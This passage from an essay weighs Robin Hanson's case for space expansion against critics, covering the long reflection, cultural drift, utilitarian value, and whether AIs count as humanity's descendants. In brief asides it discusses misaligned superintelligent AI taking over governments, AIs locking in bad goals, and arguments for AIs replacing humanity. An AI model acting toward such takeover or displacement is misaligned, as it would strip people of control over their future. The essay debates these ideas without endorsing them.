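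Humanity would lose little by waiting a million years, which is half a percent of 200 million years, the shortest time before our descendants would be expected to meet another civilization under the grabby aliens model. Supporters of waiting can therefore argue that even a small reduction in the risk of a permanent mistake is worth a very long delay.

Hanson criticized the idea in 2021, mainly because of the control it would need. Many people's small choices often push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are too hard to reverse. He thinks preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would amount to a world government. Ord had hoped to make humanity safe with as few binding international rules as possible, and had warned that a single point of control could lock in bad values.

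Hanson also doubts that the reflection would end. People who grew up in a static world of debate would come to see it as normal and even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision forever. His more general fear that a world government might "rot" also applies, because no rival would be left to replace it.

According to the EA Forum entry, Hanson and Felix Stocker also object that making humanity safe would almost certainly require irreversible decisions about space, global governance and human enhancement, which people were supposed to consider first during the reflection.

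One defender replied that a long reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that whether a change is reversible depends on how much effort you allow for reversing it. With enough effort, perhaps everything except extinction is reversible.

This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to freeze society as a whole. But the case for delaying interstellar departure is unusually clear, since nobody at home can recall colonists travelling close to the speed of light. Banning only departure during a reflection could leave most of life free to change, and Hanson allows that society might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. In practice this would be the ban he fears, with a promised end date, and its supporters would still have to say who enforces it and who decides when it ends.

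AI might make the wait much shorter. A colleague of the researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, writes in the essay *For A Deep Reflection* that Ord never meant the proposal to be exact and that freezing progress for a thousand years isn't tenable. But once AI can automate thinking, a few years of reflection might achieve more than humans could in a thousand.

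A pause of a few years would avoid much of the stagnation that Hanson fears, because society would have little time to get used to the pause. It might not need a ban if nobody could reach the stars that soon. But AI that speeds up philosophy would probably speed up rocket engineering too. And if the reflection ended with advice to stay at home, or to expand only in certain ways, someone would still have to impose that on everyone who disagreed.

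A reader of the essay objected that any step of reasoning can be wrong, so a long chain of reasoning never tested against the world is likely to contain a serious mistake. The reader preferred that humanity reflect and expand at the same time. That would avoid the delay, but groups that left early might be too far away to be affected by any conclusion people later reached.

### Cultural drift

Even if nobody forbids expansion, civilization might not last long enough to attempt it. Hanson's second obstacle is cultural drift, his term for change in a society's norms that weak competition between cultures no longer corrects, so that the norms become harmful to its survival. He explains it through a history of eight contests, two in each of four eras:

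| Era | Doubling time | Contest between individuals | Contest between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 40 million years | organisms with different genes | species |
| Foragers | 250,000 years | prestige | bands of about 30 people |
| Farmers | 1,000 years | trade and wealth | empires |
| Industry | 20 years | rank within organizations | firms and other organizations |

The doubling times are rough, and one reader noticed that they measure different things: the size of the largest brains in the animal era, the human population in the next two eras, and the world economy in the last.

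Humans copy habits from one another, which lets them adapt much faster than genes allow, but they can copy harmful habits too. In Hanson's account, norms stayed healthy because groups with bad ones tended to lose to groups with better ones. This process requires many different cultures, some of which must fail.

Industry weakened both conditions. States merged peasant cultures into national ones, and then travel, talk and trade merged national elites into something close to a single world culture. Cultures now rarely die out because of wealth, health and peace. For about a century, people in that world culture have also celebrated activists who change its norms, so norms change faster while fewer cultural failures correct them. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a summary of Hanson's view, describes differences in fertility as the main remaining selection pressure, which takes centuries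 to have much effect.

Firms have less of this problem because competitors replace those whose internal cultures decay. Capitalism therefore keeps improving technology and commerce, which changes conditions faster than norms can adapt to them. Hanson sees falling fertility as a symptom. He expects our civilization to fall and others with quite different values to replace it, which would delay Earth's chance to become grabby by several centuries.

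Hanson looks for historical support in *Civs Rot*. A great civilization is first rich, unified and rising, then rich, unified and falling, and finally poor and divided, as it was before its rise. Since growth turns negative while wealth and unity are still high, Hanson infers that something else, which he calls culture, went wrong first. He also infers that poverty and division help culture recover, because poor and divided societies stop declining.

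That is a lot to infer from such a simple pattern. Anyone who picks out unusually successful periods should expect worse ones to follow, even if success does no damage. Hanson himself mentions this "regression to the mean." A reader added that in the standard mathematical model of predators and prey, predator numbers crash repeatedly even though the underlying birth, death and hunting rates never change. A civilization could similarly collapse without its culture decaying first.

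Other readers deny that a world monoculture exists, and point to the rivalry between China, militant Islam and the West. Hanson answered a similar point in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, saying that people who praise diversity want many kinds of food, clothes and holidays, but not different fundamental values about gender, family or religion. When Rutt said that the United States looks like two evenly matched cultures, Hanson replied that they are in national politics, but not in universities, the media or the law. These replies are more persuasive about Western elites than about the world as a whole.

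Hanson thinks that AI able to replace humans in most jobs would probably suffer from the same drift. This is plausible if AI systems absorb their norms from one shared culture and nothing removes the norms that work badly. But he also expects artificial life to make selection much stronger, which should correct drift. Which effect is stronger depends on whether AI systems compete as many separate groups or all follow the same norms. The stable AI that Assadi describes would not drift at all, but its norms might still become harmful if the world changed.

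After Hanson warned about futarchy, a reader asked why he took extinction through a misaligned world government seriously but seemed so relaxed about misaligned superintelligent AI, which would probably set up very effective governments of its own. Hanson replied that he sees many risks that all our descendants pose, but few that are specific to AI or especially large with it. His position is consistent, but he did not explain in that reply why AI would be any less prone to drift, which the reader had also asked. If Assadi is right that AI could hold its goals fixed indefinitely, a bad goal might also be harder to get rid of in an AI than in a human government.

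As a remedy, Hanson proposes that a large group adopt a measurable goal that its members can treat as sacred and that a collapsing civilization could not reach, such as having a million people live in space as early as possible. The group would then use a futarchy to pursue it. A million people could live in orbit without anyone leaving for another star, so the goal would mostly help keep civilization working. The remedy also relies on futarchy, which Hanson worries about a world government using. He suggests a "big regional futarchy", which would at least leave some rivals outside it.

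A delay of several centuries barely affects the prediction that some of our descendants will expand, because the 2021 model allows about ten million years for them to do so. In October 2026 Hanson went further, writing that unless we find ways to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation, our civilizations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely".

Even if civilization repeatedly collapsed and recovered, each recovery would bring another chance to leave Earth. Suppose each cycle takes a thousand years and has only a one in a thousand chance of founding colonies that last. Ten million years contain 10,000 cycles, and the chance that all fail is about 1 in 22,000. Expansion would be less likely if each collapse used up resources that the next civilization needed, or if one collapse killed everybody.

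Drift alone would therefore mostly change when our descendants expand and what they value when they do. It would also tend to break up a world government, and nobody could enforce a ban on expansion in a poor and divided world. A more serious threat to Hanson's prediction is a government competent enough to hold together and suppress its rivals while its population slowly disappears.

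## Whether expansion would be good

A government that kept everyone at home would do lasting harm only if expansion was worthwhile, and Hanson thinks it is. When Callard asked him on Minds Almost Meeting how he differed from people who doubt we will last long enough to expand, he said he disagreed with them about what to want and wasn't disputing their forecast. He gave her four main reasons to want expansion, and she objected to each.

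### Ambition without a limit

Hanson says that being a good person takes only so much, but there is no limit to the wonderful things humanity could bring about, so he asks why not try for as much as possible. Callard responds by comparing two employees. One earns enough to support his family, enjoys his hobbies and is happy to stop rising at some point. The other always wants the next promotion. She asks why humanity should model itself on the insatiable one, and whether that would make us any happier. The contented employee can answer "Why not?" by saying he doesn't feel like it, so the question gives him no reason to change.

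Callard also asks what would happen if, just before some giant achievement, we learned that the universe was far larger than we had thought. Hanson replies that achievement doesn't have to be relative, and that if our picture of the universe grows tenfold and we do ten times as much, we are ten times grander. Callard points out that nothing would ever count as success then, and humanity would be on a treadmill.

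When she pressed him about the contented employee, Hanson returned to his prediction that some parts of humanity will expand unless something stops them, and said that each of us can choose which part to identify with. That may be true, but it gives the contented employee no reason to choose one part over another.

Callard also noticed that Hanson tends to treat "expanded" and "improved" as the same thing. Hanson responded by listing things that have grown over history, including population, territory, energy use, technical ability and knowledge. Most people would call at least some of this growth an improvement. But they value it largely for what it brought, such as longer lives and less hunger, so the list only weakly supports growth without such benefits.

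### A respect worth earning

Hanson also appeals to status. If most civilizations like ours never become grabby, he expects people to want to be among the winners. Callard asked whether this was a kind of bullying. Hanson compared it to the way poor countries copy rich ones. He recalled a World Bank president saying that his analysts thought hospitals were a poor use of money in poor countries, but that people there wanted them for dignity. Callard instead concluded that if status matters that much to people, we might imitate grabby aliens even when it did us no good.

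Hanson then gave a better version of the argument, saying that from about one billion to a hundred billion years from now, neighbouring civilizations could exchange messages. Ours might learn about hundreds or thousands of others before cosmic expansion cut them all off. These would be the most advanced creatures we can imagine. "If there are no real gods, these are the gods that will exist," he said, and we might want to deserve their respect as well as get it.

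Wanting to earn respect is more than wanting to win, because a civilization could seize a million galaxies and deserve only contempt. But it also makes expansion less important, because a civilization earns respect for whatever is admirable about it, and territory mainly helps others notice it. Hanson mentions that a civilization that stays home could send messages or leave ruins for others to find.

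### Filling empty space

The most widely appealing reason to expand is the number of lives it could add. Over the next billion years, the nearest million galaxies will either stay empty or fill with our descendants, and if those descendants find their lives worth living, a utilitarian can add up the value. Callard objected that other grabby civilizations will fill the universe with valuable lives anyway. Hanson admitted that our civilization might not raise the total by a large percentage, but said it could still add to it. Callard compared the unused space to an empty office building.

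If every good life counts equally, her objection fails, because lives in distant galaxies don't make additional lives here less valuable. However, Hanson also expects other grabby civilizations to take this space eventually, so much of what we would add would come from settling it sooner. If the region stayed in use for a hundred billion years whoever settled it, settling it a billion years sooner would add about 1 percent, which is still an enormous number of lives. For the other 99 percent, our expansion would add value only if our descendants used the space better than the aliens would, and the argument gives no reason to think they would.

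### Persistence and legacies

Hanson's remaining reason is loyalty. For ten thousand years, societies have fought to avoid being wiped out and to preserve their music, dress and myths, even though a defeat would barely have changed the size of the world's population a thousand years later. He expects the same attitude in the long run, because cultural selection favors cultures that defend and promote themselves.

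Callard asked why she should identify with descendants who may be AIs or simulated brains, when she might prefer to cheer for some group of aliens. She also defended the traditionalists who resist change. Without a language, a literature and a way of life of our own, she said, nothing would count as our victory. People who give these up to compete might end up as much like the aliens as possible.

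Hanson replied that if a culture clings to one feature that puts it at a disadvantage, it may lose all its other features too. Firms face the same problem when they decide how much of their culture to give up to adapt. He thinks it is better to give up some of a culture than all or none of it.

Hanson suggests keeping what he calls legacies, features that became fixed at some point and then lasted because they are hard to change. For example, many cities stand where rivers meet, which once made them good places for shipping. The shipping hardly matters now, but people stay because other people are there. Computer languages last for similar reasons, and he thinks English and parts of the structure of our minds might too. Keeping such features would barely reduce our descendants' chances in competition.

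Callard pointed out that she had asked what we should preserve, while Hanson had described what would be easy to preserve. She would be glad to see Homer or Shakespeare survive, but if the human contribution to the universe is the location of some cities, the aliens may well have something better. Hanson agreed that there is a trade-off between our chances of lasting and the worth of what lasts. He then suggested human love as a possible legacy, which might be especially worth keeping if only a tenth of alien species had it. But if another way of bonding could easily displace love, keeping it would be hard, and then he "might say give up".

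Hanson could have given a stronger answer from his own work on the frontier. He argued there that selection acts only weakly on settlers who stay behind, so most of our descendants might be able to keep Shakespeare and love. The resources these require would then matter mainly for the few still racing to expand.

### From "will" to "should"

Hanson comes close to treating a prediction as a reason when he appeals to loyalty. Selection may explain why societies want to persist, but it doesn't show that they ought to, or that what persists is good. Farming spread even though it left early farmers worse off. Hanson also thinks many norms now spreading among the world's elites are harmful, so he can't believe that whatever spreads is good.

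Hanson puts more trust in norms that have survived long competition between societies. He opens his October 2026 post "Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality" by remarking that individuals often have good reasons to indulge in delusions, such as astrology or a belief in their own destiny. Two weeks earlier he had called morality collective, something people coordinate to define and enforce. His theory of cultural drift gives one reason to prefer evolved norms, which is that societies with bad norms tended to fail. But this is evidence only that the surviving norms helped societies last. Norms that send young men to die in wars of conquest, or keep women at home having children, might also have helped societies last.

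The prediction can still support the recommendation indirectly. If someone is going to expand whatever we do, a person who would rather everyone stayed home may do better to make sure humane people are among those who leave. The prediction also suggests that stopping everyone would require an authority with dangerous powers. Both points are weaker the more likely a ban is to work, and Hanson takes that possibility seriously.

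### Alexander's provincial values

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made a sharper objection to Hanson's view of the future in *Book Review* (2016), which discusses Hanson's *The Age of Em*. The book forecasts a world run by "ems", human minds copied onto computers. Trillions of ems work very long hours for subsistence wages, and most are content because employers copy people who like hard work. Hanson advises readers who dislike this world to look at it first from a typical em's point of view. Alexander concedes that it's hard to argue with a world of happy workers on utilitarian grounds. But he says the same about the food, safety and jobs in *Brave New World*, and he would defend his "provincial arbitrary values" anyway.

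Alexander is also suspicious of people who say they approve in advance of whatever our descendants come to value. They usually imagine values slightly more progressive than their own, and get angry at anyone who describes future values that sound bad. He credits Hanson with describing a future that would upset such people, but isn't sure Hanson deserves credit for not being upset himself.

Alexander's worst case is an economy with no people in it. He imagines a car battery company that replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Banks that exist only to grow replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Such an economy might conquer other worlds for their resources, and all of it would be pointless. Alexander thinks ems would be much of the way to such an economy once employers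 could remove daydreaming and sexual desire from ems' minds.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that competition would repair and reuse human traits more often than discard them, since those traits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete. Workers who take breaks get more done. A wandering mind finds hidden problems and opportunities, and love helps people form and keep relationships. He adds that Alexander, who has a demanding job and still writes long essays in his spare time, is the sort of person an em economy would copy.

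This is a good reply about the early em era, which is all Hanson claims to describe. He offers no long-term assurances and says it is reasonable to worry about what we would lose. One reader pointed out that a slightly more efficient em could take over a whole industry through its copies, so finding improvements would be very profitable. Expansion across galaxies leaves millions of years to find them.

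Another critic later said that Hanson doesn't want the future to go well by anything like present human values. Hanson replied that he does have values, and that the age of ems would contain much that he values, probably more than today's world does. He also preferred an age of ems without constraints to a long reflection that never ended. So he and Alexander disagree partly about how much competition would destroy, and partly about how much of what would be lost is worth saving. Ems' satisfaction with their lives can't settle the second question, because employers would have chosen them for being satisfied.

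### Suffering and war

Hanson's argument about empty space assumes that the lives filling it would be good. Buhler, writing about expansion in general, gives a reason to doubt this. He imagines two groups that want to spread pleasure through space. One also cares about preventing suffering, while the other doesn't mind it. Suppose that expanding at full speed causes *x* units of suffering for every 10 units of value, and that one unit of value makes up for one unit of suffering. If *x* is 4, the group that cares about suffering sees a gain of 6, and the other group sees a gain of 10. If *x* is more than 10, the first group would prefer not to expand, but the second still would.

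Humane colonists who think expansion is worthwhile still have to spend time and resources on being careful. They can wait until the race is over to create happy lives, as Shulman suggests, but they have to prevent suffering in the colonizing machines and in conflicts along the way. Buhler therefore expects the most successful expanders to care relatively little about suffering. He is very uncertain how strong this effect is, and it would be small if safeguards took almost no time or resources.

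Buhler also concludes that if competition pushes all grabby civilizations towards similar values, our descendants may treat the universe no better than aliens would. This bears on Callard's question about whom to cheer for, because the main reason left to prefer our descendants is that they would reach our part of the universe sooner.

In discussing war with Callard, Hanson said that colonists, or the settlements they leave behind, could come back with better weapons or in search of resources we had been saving. She asked whether it wouldn't then be right to keep them from leaving, if we could reasonably predict that they would return to kill or enslave us. He answered that people have always lived in a world of competing powers and that many don't find it such a terrible place, though terrible things occasionally happen. His answer fairly describes the past for those who survived it, but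 it is less reassuring about rivals who might be able to destroy whole planets.

Two scholars have developed the war objection against space expansion in general. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in his 2020 book *Dark Skies* that settling the solar system would make catastrophic war and tyranny more likely, partly because anyone who can deflect an asteroid from Earth could also aim one at it. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that colonists would diverge into many species, too far apart for any government to keep the peace, and that mutual fear could lead them to strike first. Torres recommended delaying colonization for as long as possible. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in the same journal that this argument was unpersuasive and that taking it too seriously could keep humanity from flourishing in space.

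Deudney's argument applies mostly to distances over which Hanson thinks a central government could still keep order. Torres's argument applies to interstellar distances, and how much it should worry us depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage there. If defence takes as few resources as Hanson assumes, most wars of conquest wouldn't be worth starting. But a weapon that destroys a colony without capturing it might take far fewer resources than an invasion.

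### Are AIs our descendants?

Hanson told Callard that within a few thousand years our descendants will most likely be artificial, made in factories. If he is right, whoever settles the stars will almost certainly be some kind of AI, and the appeal to loyalty works only if AIs count as our descendants.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AIs count as our descendants. He defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants, and says that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been in culture instead of DNA. He says we are now giving AIs our tendencies towards things like laughter, friendship, law and inquiry, and AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass them on. He compares people who want to hold AI back to someone who would stop anyone from leaving Earth for fear that people in space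 would one day outnumber those at home. He argues that before any space people exist, it makes no evolutionary sense to side against them, because they would be our descendants too.

Hanson calls fighting one's own descendants "a huge evolutionary mistake", since natural selection produces instincts that favour descendants, even very different ones. This is his most direct inference from what selection does to what we should do, and it has the same weakness as before. Someone who doesn't want to create something that might kill them isn't mistaken just because natural selection would favour a different attitude.

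Hanson's broad definition of genes causes another problem. He expects grabby civilizations to study one another and copy what they admire. Aliens who adopted our music and laws would then carry some of our "genes" too, making it harder to distinguish our descendants from everyone else. Someone loyal to whoever carries our culture might be satisfied if we sent aliens a message that persuaded them to adopt it, even if we never expanded.

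Hanson also thinks that much fear of AI is "othering", hostility towards something because it is different. He returned to this theme in a September 2026 post, "Don't Other AIs". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers him directly in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*. Carlsmith accepts that worrying about AI means fearing an uncontrolled other, and that this is in some tension with liberal tolerance, but he questions whether such fear is always bad.

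In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Hendrycks criticizes the idea of replacing humanity, though he doesn't name Hanson. His main target is total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of wellbeing without favouring any species. Under this view, AIs would get nearly all resources if they could turn them into pleasure much more efficiently than people can. Hendrycks cites a paper by Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that describes a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. He fears that utilitarians at AI companies would risk human extinction for a future like that. He also criticizes "accelerationists", who welcome AI successors because they would be fitter or more intelligent. He quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AIs will be morally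 superior, and about 5% because AIs will be fitter to survive.

Hanson's reasons overlap with both groups, since he counts future lives and also appeals to what selection favors. But there are limits to arguing against a view because its conclusions are unpopular. In a forum discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one reader complained that Hendrycks essentially assumes impartiality must be wrong because he dislikes its conclusions, which slave owners would have disliked too. The same reader noted that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control, because AIs might have no wellbeing or might suffer.

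Hendrycks's alternative, Eigenism, weights our concern for others by how closely connected we are to them. Another reader objected that the paper on it gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Eigenism also wouldn't settle the disagreement with Hanson, who argues that AIs are our descendants because they are closely connected to us. Hendrycks and Hanson would still have to agree on whether inherited culture is the kind of connection that counts.

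In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, the transhumanist James Hughes (2026) welcomes the gradual, democratic enhancement of human beings but opposes creating completely alien machine minds, and he thinks nothing obliges us to build our own replacements. Strangeness alone can't justify this distinction for very long, because after a million years of gradual enhancement our biological descendants might be as alien to us as any machine. They would still differ from the machines, though, because each generation would have had some say in how the next one changed.
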